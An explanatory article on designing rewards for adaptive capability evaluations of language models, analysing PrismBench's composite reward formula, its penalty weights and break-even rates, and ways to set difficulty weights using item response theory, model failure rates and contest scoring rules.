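# Reward Design for Adaptive Capability Evaluation

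## What an adaptive evaluation does and what its reward is for

A capability evaluation gives an AI model (the tested model) tasks to find out what it can do. In a fixed evaluation, researchers choose the tasks beforehand and give every tested model the same ones. In an adaptive evaluation, the results so far determine what to test next, and often when to stop. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines adaptive evaluation this way in its survey of 119 papers on more efficient ways to test language models.

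Adaptive evaluation comes from educational testing. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the usual procedure to language models and medical questions. The program picks the first question at random and updates an estimate of the model's ability after each answer. It then picks the unused question that would make the estimate most precise, and can stop once the remaining error is small enough. This helps because a question's usefulness depends on which model answers it. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) simulated a model improving over the course of its training and found that the most informative questions on a commonsense test were very easy at the start and very difficult by the end.

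Ling and colleagues list several drawbacks of adaptive testing. It takes longer because the tasks have to run one after another. Each model gets its own sequence of tasks, which makes models harder to compare and results harder to reproduce. The tasks a model gets may also no longer represent the whole collection.

### Scores, cells and capability maps

*PrismBench* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2026) begins its case for an adaptive test of programming ability with a small example. Two models each try four coding tasks. Model A fails only task 4, and model B fails only task 2. Both score 3 out of 4, although they fail different tasks.

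This is an objection to averaging, not to fixed tests, since a fixed test that published its results task by task would show the difference. The argument for adapting comes from the need for repeated trials, which are the only way to tell whether model A always fails task 4 or was just unlucky. Majdinasab and colleagues point out that ten trials on each of 1,000 tasks take 10,000 queries. An evaluator who cannot afford that many can try many tasks once or a few tasks often. An adaptive procedure can repeat the tasks where repetition seems most useful.

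To say where that is, the evaluator needs to divide tasks into *cells*, each a combination of one skill and one difficulty level, such as recursion at medium difficulty. A *capability map* is the set of estimates of how well the tested model does in each cell, with the uncertainty of each. The uncertainty matters because one failure in one trial and twenty failures in twenty trials give the same failure rate, but only the latter is good evidence of a weakness.

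### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The *reward* is the number that an adaptive evaluation assigns to one run of one task and uses to decide where to test next. The *reported result* is what readers of the evaluation see, such as the share of tasks the model solved. The *training reward* is part of a separate activity, reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model's weights so that it earns more reward.

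Two tasks can earn different rewards even when their reported results are the same. Suppose that solving a task earns a base score of 5 multiplied by a difficulty weight, which is 1 for very easy tasks and 5 for very hard ones. If a model solves one task of each kind on the first try, the rewards are 5 and 25, but the reported success rate is one out of one in both cells. The higher reward makes the search more likely to continue from that point in the tree, but it doesn't mean that the model is five times as good at anything.

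Hofmann and colleagues divide an evaluation into selecting the items, scoring each answer, and aggregating the scores into a result. In these terms, the reward is used to select items. PrismBench keeps the reward out of its formula for a concept's success rate, which is the number of solved nodes divided by the number of nodes that involve the concept. The reward still affects this rate indirectly, because it helps determine which nodes are counted.

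The reward in Majdinasab and colleagues' benchmark is easy to confuse with a training reward, because they describe the benchmark as a reinforcement learning environment. The search learns in that environment, by repeatedly updating its estimate of the reward to expect from each cell (the *node value*). The tested model's weights do not change during the evaluation. The model sees error messages while it works on a task, but it does not carry them over to the next one.

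### How PrismBench is built

PrismBench covers ten programming concepts: loops, conditionals, functions, data structures, algorithms, error handling, recursion, sorting, searching and dynamic programming (breaking a problem into overlapping smaller problems and solving each once). It has five difficulty levels, from very easy to very hard. An earlier version, *Prism* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2025), tested five models. The journal version tests eight, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama 3.1. All of them date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are useful for seeing how the method behaves but not for judging current models.

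A task may call for several concepts at once. Ten concepts allow 1,023 combinations, which makes 5,115 cells over the five levels, compared with 50 if each task used a single concept. An evaluation cannot visit them all. A complete run on GPT-4o took 1,153 queries and cost about 20 dollars. A node used about six queries on average across the experiments, so a run of that size covers about 200 nodes.

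PrismBench therefore arranges the cells as nodes in a tree and grows only parts of it. The search begins with nodes that together cover the ten concepts at the lowest difficulty. Each new node either adds a concept to its parent's or raises the difficulty. A node may have more than one parent. For example, the node for recursion combined with dynamic programming sits below both the recursion node and the dynamic programming node, and a result there updates the estimates for both. This is a reasonable way to get more from scarce data, but it assumes that trouble with a combination is evidence of trouble with its parts, when a model might handle each concept well and struggle only with the combination.

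### What happens at one node

When the search reaches a node, a separate model, the task designer, writes a new programming problem for that combination of concepts and difficulty. In one published example, for conditionals and functions at the very easy level, the task is to write a function that checks whether an integer is even or odd. GPT-4o-mini designed all the tasks in the experiments, so that "hard" would mean roughly the same thing for every tested model.

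The tested model then writes a set of tests from the problem description alone. Separately, it writes a solution from the same description, without seeing the tests. A sandbox (a closed environment for running code) runs the solution against the tests. If the solution passes every test, the node is finished after three queries: one for the task, one for the tests and one for the solution.

Otherwise the run shows a *test failure* (the program ran but gave a wrong result on a test), an *execution error* (the program crashed or could not run, so the test gave no result), or both. The tested model receives the output and may submit a repaired solution, up to three times. Each submitted solution is an *attempt*. If the last repair also fails, one query goes to the *fixer*, a final repair step that receives the problem, the history of attempts, the tests and the failures. PrismBench allows a different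 model in this role, but in the published experiments the tested model was its own fixer.

The reward depends on what happened when the code ran and on how many repairs it took, and no language model judges the answers along the way. This removes the bias a judge could introduce, but the tests can still introduce bias because the tested model wrote them. Majdinasab and colleagues found that GPT-4o often put wrong expected values into its tests, so that correct solutions failed. The order of the steps makes this worse, because the three ordinary repairs come first and change only the solution, while only the fixer can correct a test. A model with a right answer and a wrong test can therefore use up all three ordinary repairs before the fixer can correct the test. A failed node is thus evidence about the whole chain of understanding, testing, coding and repairing, not about coding alone.

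### Three phases and a search method from games

A run of PrismBench has three phases, and it moves from one to the next when the node values have stopped changing much.

- *Capability mapping* explores the tree broadly and rewards success, with more reward for harder tasks.
- *Challenge discovery* starts from the low-valued nodes of the mapping phase and rewards failure, in order to find combinations that the model consistently gets wrong.
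- *Comprehensive evaluation* returns to the nodes where the model did badly and poses five variations of the task at each, to separate a weakness from an accident.

Monte Carlo tree search picks the nodes. The method dates from 2006 and became popular in game-playing programs. *Comparison of Monte Carlo Tree Search Variants* (Guba and Gemrot, 2025) describes its basic four-step loop.

1. *Select.* Starting at the root, the program follows promising branches down through the part of the tree that it already knows.
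2. *Expand.* It adds a new node at the place it has reached.
3. *Run.* It plays the game on from there, usually with random moves, and notes the score. In PrismBench the run is the procedure of the previous section, from writing a task to the last repair.
4. *Pass the result up.* The score changes the estimates of the nodes on the path back to the root, and so affects the next selection.

The hard part is choosing which branch to explore next. A program that always returns to the best-looking branch may be following a lucky first result and never learn that a neighbouring branch was better, while one that always tries something new never learns how good any branch is. The usual compromise is to add a bonus to each branch's average score, with larger bonuses for branches that have had fewer visits, so that the program eventually tries the neglected ones.

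Evaluations differ from games in two ways that matter here. First, each run takes more resources in an evaluation, so the search has fewer of them. Guba and Gemrot allowed their game programs between 1,000 and 10,000 runs per search, while PrismBench has a few hundred nodes for the whole evaluation. A single odd result therefore has more effect. Second, a game program searches only to pick one move and can then forget the branches it neglected. An evaluation is meant to produce the tree itself, so a neglected branch leaves some of the model's abilities unmeasured.

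### What a reward can be for

The reward determines where the search goes, so the evaluator has to know what the search is meant to achieve. It can serve at least three purposes, which require searching in different places.

One purpose of an adaptive evaluation is to map a model's abilities. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) divides mathematics into 78 capabilities and assumes that a model's score varies smoothly between related ones, so a result on one helps predict results on others like it. The procedure can then test the capability whose score is most uncertain, or the one whose result would most reduce uncertainty across the whole field. This choice does not depend on whether the model is likely to succeed or fail. The map can show differences that a total score hides. In tests of all 78 capabilities, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet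 were both consistently strong, but o3-mini was slightly ahead in geometry and Claude in linear algebra.

Another purpose is to find failures. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses Monte Carlo tree search, but its selection rule favours nodes that have led to many failures and had few visits. It aims to find failure modes, which are recurring patterns of wrong answers with a common cause, rather than just failure cases, which are single wrong answers. In searches that began from questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the paper reports an error rate of 65% for GPT-4o-mini. This shows that the search is good at finding failures, but it does not estimate how often the model errs on ordinary MMLU questions, because the search targets questions the model is likely to get wrong.

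The remaining purpose is to rank models. Only the order has to be right, so a task that every candidate solves, or every candidate fails, contributes nothing to the ranking. Hofmann and colleagues check their adaptive method partly by measuring how far a model's predicted rank is from its rank on a different test of the same ability. With ten questions per test, the average difference was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an existing method using the same number of questions.

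A cell where the tested model has failed nine out of ten times is an excellent place to return to if the goal is to find failures, since the next query will probably produce another. If the goal is mapping, that cell is close to finished, and the next query would be more useful in a cell with one trial or none. If the goal is ranking, the cell's value depends on how the other models perform there, and it has no value if they fail too.

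PrismBench tries to do all three in a single run. The first phase maps, the later phases search for failures, and Majdinasab and colleagues then compare the eight models on success rates from the whole tree, including every phase. They defend the comparison by arguing that every model faces the same space of cells, the same rules and the same rewards, even if no two models meet the same tasks. This treats the models equally but doesn't ensure that they get the same mix of easy and hard cells, which affects any average over visited nodes.

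## The composite reward, term by term

PrismBench's later phases reward failure, but they build on the tree the mapping phase produces, so the mapping reward affects the whole evaluation. Majdinasab and colleagues point out that heavier penalties for failed tests and errors lower the reward at every node and make the entire evaluation harder.

The mapping reward is *composite*, meaning that it combines several facts about a run in one number.

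### The formula and its weights

For one run of one task, the reward is

reward = S · B · w(d) − [2f + 3e + 1(n − 1) + 5h]

- *S* is 1 if the model solved the task and 0 if it did not.
- *B · w(d)* is the success reward. The base score B is the same for every task and doesn't shrink with the number of attempts. The difficulty weight w(d) rises with the difficulty level d.
- *f* is the share of tests that ended in a test failure. Its weight is 2.
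- *e* is the share of tests that ended in an execution error. Its weight is 3.
- *n* is the number of attempts. The first is free, and each further one costs 1.
- *h* is 1 if the run went to the fixer and 0 otherwise. Using the fixer costs 5.

Suppose a model writes ten tests for a task and uses all three of its repairs, and the fixer's version still gives a wrong result on two tests and crashes on one. Then f is 0.2, e is 0.1, n is 4 and h is 1, so the penalty is 0.4 + 0.3 + 3 + 5 = 8.7. The task remains unsolved, so the run gets no success reward and its total reward is −8.7.

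The weights 2, 3, 1 and 5 come from the published experiments. Majdinasab and colleagues treat them as settings that an evaluator chooses according to what the evaluation should emphasise. For example, one evaluator might care more about repairing programs than about strictly correct solutions, and another might want wrong results to count for more than crashes. Because changing the weights changes the evaluation, the researchers used the same weights for all eight models.

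### What the published formula leaves open

The formula above is an interpretation of the published one, which has a plus sign in front of the penalty even though all four weights are positive. Taken literally, the published formula would raise the reward for every failed test. With an illustrative base score of 5 and a difficulty weight of 1, a model that failed a very easy task completely would earn 10, while a model that solved it on the first try would earn 5.

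The plus sign in the formula cannot be meant to add errors and failures to the reward, because Majdinasab and colleagues write that high weights for them decrease the reward and that a model earns more the better it does. Either the weights enter the calculation as negative numbers or the plus sign is a mistake, and in both cases errors and failures are subtracted. Their 2025 preprint has the same plus sign, which was not corrected in the journal version.

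The published formula also has no S. Without the accompanying text, it would give every run the success reward, so a model that completely failed a very hard task would receive 25 − 10 = 15, three times the reward for a clean success on a very easy one. The text rules out this reading by defining the base score as a reward for passing the challenge. The preprint has b(s) for the base score, which suggests that it could vary, but the journal version has only b.

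A larger gap is that the journal article gives no value for the base score B or for any difficulty weight w(d), although its table of settings even lists the number of convergence checks. The article states only that harder levels have higher weights. Because the penalties are fixed amounts, a fixer penalty of 5 cancels a success worth 5 but barely reduces one worth 100. Without B and w(d), a reader cannot work out the reward for any successful run or how strongly the penalties affected the search. The same table sets a threshold of 0.4 for node values in the mapping phase, on a scale that the article calls normalized. This suggests that PrismBench rescales the rewards or the node values at some point, but the article does not explain how.

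It is also unclear which attempt the shares f and e refer to. PrismBench records the numbers of passed, failed and errored tests for every attempt, so it could use the first attempt, the last one or some combination. The article's log of one run makes this harder to determine. In that run, the model solved the task of telling even numbers from odd ones on its second attempt, and the summary marks the run as a success with ten passed tests, two failed ones and no errors. The two failures match neither attempt, because the output of the first appears to show one failure in ten tests and the output of the second shows that all tests passed.

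In this run the choice makes little difference. With the illustrative values, the success adds 5 and the extra attempt subtracts 1. The reward is 4 if the shares come from the last attempt, 3.8 if from the first (one failure in ten) and about 3.7 if from the summary (two in twelve). In other runs the difference is larger. For example, when a misspelled name makes the first program crash on every test and the second program is flawless, the reward is 4 if the last attempt counts and 1 if the first one does.

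The article also describes e loosely, as the ratio of errors in the solution, without stating what the errors are divided by. It does not specify whether the fixer's attempt counts towards n, which would take one more point off every run that uses the fixer. The limit of three repairs appears in the discussion of costs but not in the table of settings.

The code released by Majdinasab and colleagues could settle all of these points. The replication package for the paper is on a separate branch of their repository. The main branch contains an updated version of the framework that may calculate the rewards differently, so the replication branch is the better source for how the published rewards were calculated.

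The calculations below subtract the penalty. The values of f and e come from the last program that ran, and n excludes the fixer's attempt. The success reward uses the illustrative base score of 5, with difficulty weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from very easy to very hard.

### How the penalties compare in size

In a given run, each test passes, gives a wrong result or ends in an error, so the shares f and e add up to at most 1. The penalty for test results is 2 if every test gives a wrong result and reaches its maximum of 3 if every test ends in an error.

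The penalties for effort can be much larger. Three repairs subtract 3 and the fixer subtracts 5, for a total of 8, which is more than twice the maximum penalty for correctness. Effort would still outweigh correctness whatever the exact meaning of e, because test results would subtract no more than 5 even if both shares could reach 1 in the same run.

The order of steps within a run strengthens the effect. A run can fail only after the model has used all three repairs and the fixer, so every failed run incurs the full 8-point penalty for effort. Test results then lower the reward by at most 3 more points. A program that still fails one test in twenty earns −8.1, one that gives a wrong result on every test earns −10, and one that crashes on every test earns −11. The difficulty of the task does not change these rewards.

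In a solved run, by contrast, the last program has passed every test, so f and e are both zero and only effort can reduce the reward. The penalties for repairs and the fixer therefore distinguish solved runs from one another, while the penalties for wrong results and crashes distinguish failed runs. Computing f and e from the first attempt would change this, because a solved run could then lose points for its early mistakes.

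Correctness also affects the composite reward through the success reward, which failed runs do not receive. The size of this effect depends on the difficulty level. At the very easy level, a first-try success earns 5, a success through the fixer earns −3 and a complete failure without crashes earns −10. Needing the fixer lowers the reward by 8 points and failing completely lowers it by another 7, so how the model reached a solution counts slightly more than whether it reached one. At the very hard level, the same two differences are 8 and 27 points, so solving the task matters far more than solving it without help.

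### What different runs earn

The table gives the reward for the main outcomes, all with the illustrative values.

| Outcome | Penalty | Very easy | Easy | Medium | Hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first try | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Solved after one repair | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 24 |
| Solved after three repairs | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Solved only through the fixer | 8 | −3 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 |
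| Unsolved, every test gave a wrong result | 10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Unsolved, every test crashed | 11 | −11 | −11 | −11 | −11 | −11 |

The oddest entry is the −3 for a very easy task that the model solved. PrismBench adds a discounted part of each reward to the values of the nodes above, so this negative reward lowers those values and pushes the search in the same direction as a failure would, only less strongly. PrismBench's success rate still counts the run as solved.

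A model can also score −3 when its program was right from the start and the fixer only had to correct one of its tests. A model that writes a bad program, fails to repair it three times and then fixes it at the last step also scores −3. The score therefore doesn't distinguish weakness in writing tests from weakness in writing programs.

At the other end of the scale, the difficulty weight dominates. A very hard task that the model solved only through the fixer earns 17, more than a medium task solved on the first try. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether the illustrative weights reflect real differences in difficulty.

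### Expected rewards and the break-even rate

The search returns to many cells more than once, so the average reward over repeated runs matters more than the reward for any single run. A simple way to estimate it is to pretend that every run is either a clean success at the first try, which earns B · w, or a complete failure without crashes, which earns −10. If the model succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

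expected reward = p · B · w − 10(1 − p)

In a very easy cell where the model succeeds 90% of the time, the expected reward is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. In a very hard cell where it succeeds 40% of the time, the expected reward is 0.4 × 25 − 0.6 × 10 = 4.0. The very hard cell has a slightly higher expected reward, even though the model fails in most runs there.

That order happens to suit an evaluator who wants a map, because the outcome of the next run is much less certain at 40% than at 90%. But the reward doesn't measure uncertainty. If the model solved the very hard task every time, the expected reward would rise to 25, the highest possible, even though the evaluator would learn very little from further runs on that task.

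The penalties partly offset the difficulty weights. Without them, the two cells would have expected rewards of 4.5 and 10, and a very hard cell would need a success rate of only 20% to match a very easy cell that the model always solves. With them, it needs 43%, because each failure subtracts 10 points and the model fails more often in the harder cell.

The *break-even rate* is the success rate at which the expected reward is zero. Setting p · B · w equal to 10(1 − p) and solving for p gives

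p = 10 / (10 + B · w)

With B at 5, the break-even success rate is 10 / (10 + 5w). A cell tends to raise the values of the nodes above it when the model succeeds more often than this, and to lower them otherwise. The break-even rate falls from 67% at the very easy level to 29% at the very hard level, so the same success rate can count as good or bad depending on the level. For example, a model that solves half the tasks in a cell has an expected reward of −2.5 if the cell is very easy and 7.5 if it is very hard.

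The next table applies the two-outcome formula to GPT-4o's measured success rates at each level. Majdinasab and colleagues report these rates in their preprint, averaged over three runs of the benchmark.

| Level | Break-even rate | GPT-4o's success rate | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 67% | 83% | 2.5 |
| Easy | 50% | 73% | 4.6 |
| Medium | 40% | 44% | 1.0 |
| Hard | 33% | 33% | −0.1 |
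| Very hard | 29% | 26% | −0.9 |

The expected reward is highest at the easy level, where the success reward has doubled but the success rate has fallen only a little. It then drops to about zero at the hard level. Llama 3.1 405B had almost the same success rates as GPT-4o at the three lower levels, but it solved half of the hard tasks, so its expected reward peaks at 5.0 on those tasks. Llama 3.1 8B solved about a fifth of the tasks at the two easiest levels and almost none above them, so its expected reward is negative at every level.

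These figures are not reconstructions of what PrismBench calculated. The success reward values are illustrative, and the success rates include the phases that look for failures, so they are probably lower than in the mapping phase alone. The rates also count a task as solved even if the model needed repairs or the fixer, while the formula treats every success as if it needed neither.

Without that last simplification, a success incurs c penalty points on average, and the break-even rate becomes 10 / (10 + B · w − c). If the model always needs all three repairs, c is 3, and the rate rises from 67% to 83% at the very easy level but only from 29% to 31% at the very hard level. If every success comes through the fixer, c is 8, and a very hard cell breaks even at 37%. A very easy cell never breaks even, because a model that always succeeded would still score −3 on each run. The effort penalties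 therefore matter most in easy cells, where the success reward is smallest.

All of these figures depend on the base score, B. With B at 1 instead of 5, the break-even rates for clean successes are 91% at the very easy level and 67% at the very hard level. With B at 20, they are 33% and 9%. A very easy task solved through the fixer scores below zero only if B is less than 8. An evaluator who adopts the published penalty weights still has to choose B and the difficulty weights, and can do so by deciding what success rate should break even at each level and working backwards.

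## Setting the difficulty weights

Choosing a break-even rate for each level produces a set of weights, but these make sense only if tasks at higher levels are harder. The measurement used to sort tasks by difficulty can be wrong. How much more a success on a hard task should count is mostly a choice that depends on what the evaluation is for.

### Asking an author or a judge

The measure of difficulty that takes the least work is a label from whoever writes the task. In PrismBench, the task designer is given a difficulty label and writes a problem to match it. The designer's instructions name the five levels without defining them and include one sample problem, marked easy. They also tell the designer to act as an educator who tests students, so if the levels describe difficulty for anyone in particular, it is for human learners and not for the models that take the test.

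Human difficulty labels agree only roughly with model results. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark with human labels from 1 to 5. The median difficulty for models generally rose with the label, but with exceptions, such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra. The spread of difficulty also grew with the label. Such labels are more reliable for a large batch of tasks than for a single one, which is a problem for an adaptive evaluation that may pose only one task in a cell.

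Another option is to have a separate model judge the difficulty of finished tasks. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) does this in two ways. In one, the judge rates the difficulty of each exam question from 0 to 100, with no questions of known difficulty for reference. In the other, it picks the harder of two questions, and a Bradley–Terry model then turns these choices into a difficulty score for each question.

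With pairwise judging, the judge doesn't have to use a scale consistently, but the method takes many queries. That study used each question in at least 40 comparisons. At that rate, the roughly 200 tasks in a PrismBench run on GPT-4o would require 4,000 comparisons, more than three times as many queries as the run itself. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders to check whether the order affects its choice, which would double the number of queries.

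The judge's prompt should also specify for whom the judge is estimating difficulty. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 rates each task twice, once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate. The language-model rating is more relevant to difficulty weights in a model evaluation, but it is still a prediction. A judge that misses the trap in a problem will probably rate the problem as easy, even though other models may miss it too.

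### Counting who solves a task

Difficulty weights can be based on results from people or models instead of predictions. Easy2Hard-Bench, a collection of problems with standardised difficulty labels, uses both kinds of results. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that the labels for contest mathematics, competitive programming and chess come from human results, and that the labels for school mathematics, science questions and commonsense questions come from language models. A high difficulty label can therefore mean that a problem is hard for people in one subset and hard for models in another.

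Another human measure of difficulty is the time a skilled person needs. A four-hour task takes sixteen times as long as a fifteen-minute one, while the labels "easy" and "hard" give no such ratio. But time reflects length as well as difficulty. For example, renaming a variable by hand in 300 files takes hours without being hard. Time also depends on how well the person knows the material, and averaging the times of people who finished leaves out those who gave up. When a program writes the tasks during the evaluation, as in PrismBench, there are no human times unless someone does each task afterwards.

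Failure rates across models are easier to collect. *LingLanMedBench* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for traditional Chinese medicine, calculates an item's difficulty as one minus the average score of 14 models, plus half the variance of their scores. The result depends on which models are in the pool. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rated 58% of the questions as overly easy when the pool contained only large models, and more than 30% as impossible when it contained only small or only medium-sized ones. Failure rates also go out of date as models improve, because they no longer distinguish between questions that every new model solves.

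### Statistical item models

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, object to plain failure rates. In their view, an item's difficulty should depend on how capable the models that fail it are, as well as on how many fail. They therefore use item response theory, the statistical theory behind many educational tests, which estimates ability and difficulty together. Its simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model, is

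P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the ability of the tested model and δ is the difficulty of the item. If they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, 88%.

Predictions depend only on the difference between ability θ and difficulty δ, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. Difficulty therefore has no natural zero, and δ cannot serve directly as a weight. Difficulties of 1 and 2 would make the second task count twice as much as the first, but after the shift they would be 11 and 12, and the tasks would count almost equally. Using exp(δ) avoids this because the ratios between weights stay the same after a shift. Each extra unit of difficulty then multiplies the weight by about 2.7, the same factor by which it divides the odds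 of success.

A two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter, a, for each item:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − δ)))

Discrimination describes how sharply success depends on ability. When a is 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a model one unit below it 12%. When a is 0.5, the rates are 62% and 38%, so the item hardly separates the two. Ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key can lower discrimination, and the faulty tests in PrismBench could too. High discrimination near the tested model's ability also makes a task informative to an adaptive procedure.

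These statistical models give limited support to difficulty weights. If every evaluated model tries every task equally often, its estimated ability in the one-parameter model depends only on how many tasks it solved, not which ones. A task's estimated difficulty likewise depends only on how many models failed it. The one-parameter model thus changes the spacing of the failure rates but not their order, and it does not address Sun and colleagues' objection that the ability of the failing models should matter. The two-parameter model weights each success in proportion to the task's discrimination, not its difficulty.

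Difficulty matters more when models face different tasks, as they do in an adaptive evaluation. Under the one-parameter model, a model that solves 73% of tasks with a difficulty of 0 has the same ability as one that solves 50% of tasks with a difficulty of 1. The difficulty estimate corrects for this difference when the evaluator compares the models, but that doesn't mean the search should receive a larger reward for success on harder tasks.

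### Scores that define each other

Zhang and colleagues want successes on hard questions to count for more. Their method, Empirical Interaction Propagation (EIP), calculates a competence score c for each model and a difficulty score d for each question from two linked equations:

c(m) ∝ sum of d(q) / S(q) over the questions q that model m solved

d(q) ∝ sum of c(m) / F(m) over the models m that failed question q

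The method first removes questions that every model solved or every model failed, which made up 2% of the 35,550 questions in the study. It then divides the difficulty score of each question q equally among the S(q) models that solved it, and the competence score of each model m equally among the F(m) questions it failed. It repeats these two divisions until the scores stop changing.

A small invented case has three models and three questions. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the scores below are whole numbers.

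| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | solved | solved | failed | 2 |
| Question 2 | failed | solved | solved | 8 |
| Question 3 | solved | failed | failed | 7 |
| Competence score | 8 | 5 | 4 | |

Model A gets half of question 1's score and all of question 3's, for a total of 1 + 7 = 8. Model B gets half of question 1's score and half of question 2's, for a total of 1 + 4 = 5. Both solved two questions, but A scores higher because it alone solved question 3. The questions' scores are in turn computed from the models' scores. Question 3 gets all of model B's 5 and half of model C's 4, for a total of 5 + 2 = 7.

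Question 2 has the highest difficulty score even though two of the three models solved it. It is the only question that model A failed, so all of A's score of 8 goes to it. In practice, the method also gives every model and question a small equal share in each round so that the scores settle. If 85% of the weight follows the links and 15% goes into equal shares, the order in this example stays the same. With a 50/50 split, question 3 becomes the hardest.

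To check the difficulty scores, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. EIP matched the majority's choice on 90% of the pairs, compared with 63% for a simple count of failing models and 50% for the one-parameter model. The 90% figure required a pool of 30 models of mixed sizes. With models of similar size, agreement fell to between 39% and 64%.

The evidence that EIP ranks models better is weaker. In a simulation, two invented models each solved 85 of 100 questions, but one solved five hard questions and the other four. EIP ranked the model with five hard successes higher, while the one-parameter model gave them equal scores. EIP's ranking counts as correct because the study's true ranking already places the model with more hard successes first. The simulation therefore confirms that EIP applies this preference, but not that the preference is right.

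The real data include a more doubtful case. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, answered 20% of all questions correctly and still ranked above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which answered 30%. It ranked higher because it answered 5.5% of the hard questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for DeepSeek-Chat-Lite. Many of the questions were multiple-choice, so some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and a method that gives extra credit for hard questions also gives it for lucky guesses on them. Item models can include a parameter for guessing, but EIP has none.

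### PrismBench's labels and its results

If PrismBench's labels put tasks in the right order, success rates should fall from each level to the next. The table gives the rates from the journal version, which differ slightly from those in the preprint. The last column is a plain average over all eight tested models.

| Level | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
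| Very easy | 83% | 83% | 83% | 71% |
| Easy | 73% | 64% | 72% | 58% |
| Medium | 42% | 51% | 39% | 39% |
| Hard | 33% | 64% | 46% | 36% |
| Very hard | 29% | 28% | 29% | 27% |

DeepSeek-V3 solved 64% of the hard tasks but only 51% of the medium ones. The margins of error are 12 and 2 percentage points, so the ranges just overlap, and this result alone could be chance. But Llama 3.1 405B, 70B and 8B also did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. Averaged over the eight models, the success rate falls by 19 points from easy to medium and by only 3 from medium to hard. The labels separate easy tasks from very hard ones but show little sign of separating medium from hard.

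Adaptive selection may explain part of this. A model reaches many of its hard tasks through branches where it did well, so those tasks may draw on its stronger skills. Giving every model the same medium and hard tasks outside the search would show how much of the effect comes from the labels.

Majdinasab and colleagues expect the search to correct some wrong labels. If a model unexpectedly succeeds at a hard node, the node's value changes, and the search can return to it with a new task. This helps when a single task was too easy, but not when the task designer consistently labels medium tasks "hard", because each new task repeats the error. They acknowledge this risk, but using one designer for every tested model only makes the error the same for all of them. They also suggest replacing the designer with a bank of existing problems that already have difficulty ratings, such as those from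 the programming contest site Codeforces.

A wrong label directly changes the reward. With the illustrative values, the model earns 5 extra points for solving a medium task mislabeled "hard".

### How the shape of the weights changes the order

Suppose that model X solves 9 of 10 easy tasks and 2 of 10 hard ones, and model Y solves 6 easy tasks and 4 hard ones. If an easy task counts 1 and a hard task counts r, X scores 9 + 2r and Y scores 6 + 4r. Y scores higher than X when r is more than 1.5. The table shows the scores under several possible sets of weights.

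| Weights from very easy to very hard | Easy | Hard | Ratio | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Linear: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Linear from a higher start: 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6 | 8 | 1.33 | 70 | 68 |
| Exponential: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 34 | 44 |
| From measured odds: 1, 1.7, 3.8, 4.3, 6.6 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 23.9 | 27.4 |

Both linear sets rise by one per level, but they rank different models first. Adding a constant to every weight changes the ratios between the weights and can reverse the ranking. Multiplying every weight by a constant preserves the ranking, except in the full mapping reward, where it can change the ranking because the penalties are not multiplied. With a base score of 5, linear weights from 1 to 5 and a loss of 10 for each failed run, X and Y both earn 40, because Y's larger success reward offsets its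 one additional failure.

Exponential weights keep the ratio between neighbouring levels constant, but the top level soon dominates. With B at 5 and a weight of 16, a success on a very hard task earns 80, so one lucky success can offset eight complete failures. The break-even rate at that level falls from 29% to 11%.

The last row uses the average success rates of PrismBench's eight models to compare the odds of success at each level with the odds at the lowest level. Adaptive selection affects these rates, so the row illustrates a method, and its values are not recommendations. Still, the weight more than doubles from easy to medium and rises only slightly from medium to hard, which shows how far equal spacing can be from measured results.

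Security contests set the weights from participants' results, so organisers don't need to guess the difficulty in advance. rCTF is software for running capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve security challenges for points. Its documentation, *Scoring providers*, plots the default rule for a sample challenge that starts at 500 points and can fall to 100 as more teams solve it. The challenge is worth about 334 points after 10 solves, 245 after 20 and 162 after 50.

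If X and Y were teams in such a contest, their order could depend on how many other teams solved the same challenges. Suppose that 50 teams solved each easy challenge and 20 solved each hard one, and that every solver receives the final value. Y then leads by 1,952 points to 1,948. If one more team solves each hard challenge, the value of each hard challenge falls to 240 and X leads by 1,938 to 1,932, although neither X nor Y has solved anything new. rCTF offers a steeper curve that would put X ahead even with 20 solves.

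In an adaptive evaluation, weights that change during the run would also put early and late rewards on different scales, and the node values would mix the two. An evaluator who wants weights based on solve counts should therefore take the counts from a separate group of models and fix the weights before the run.

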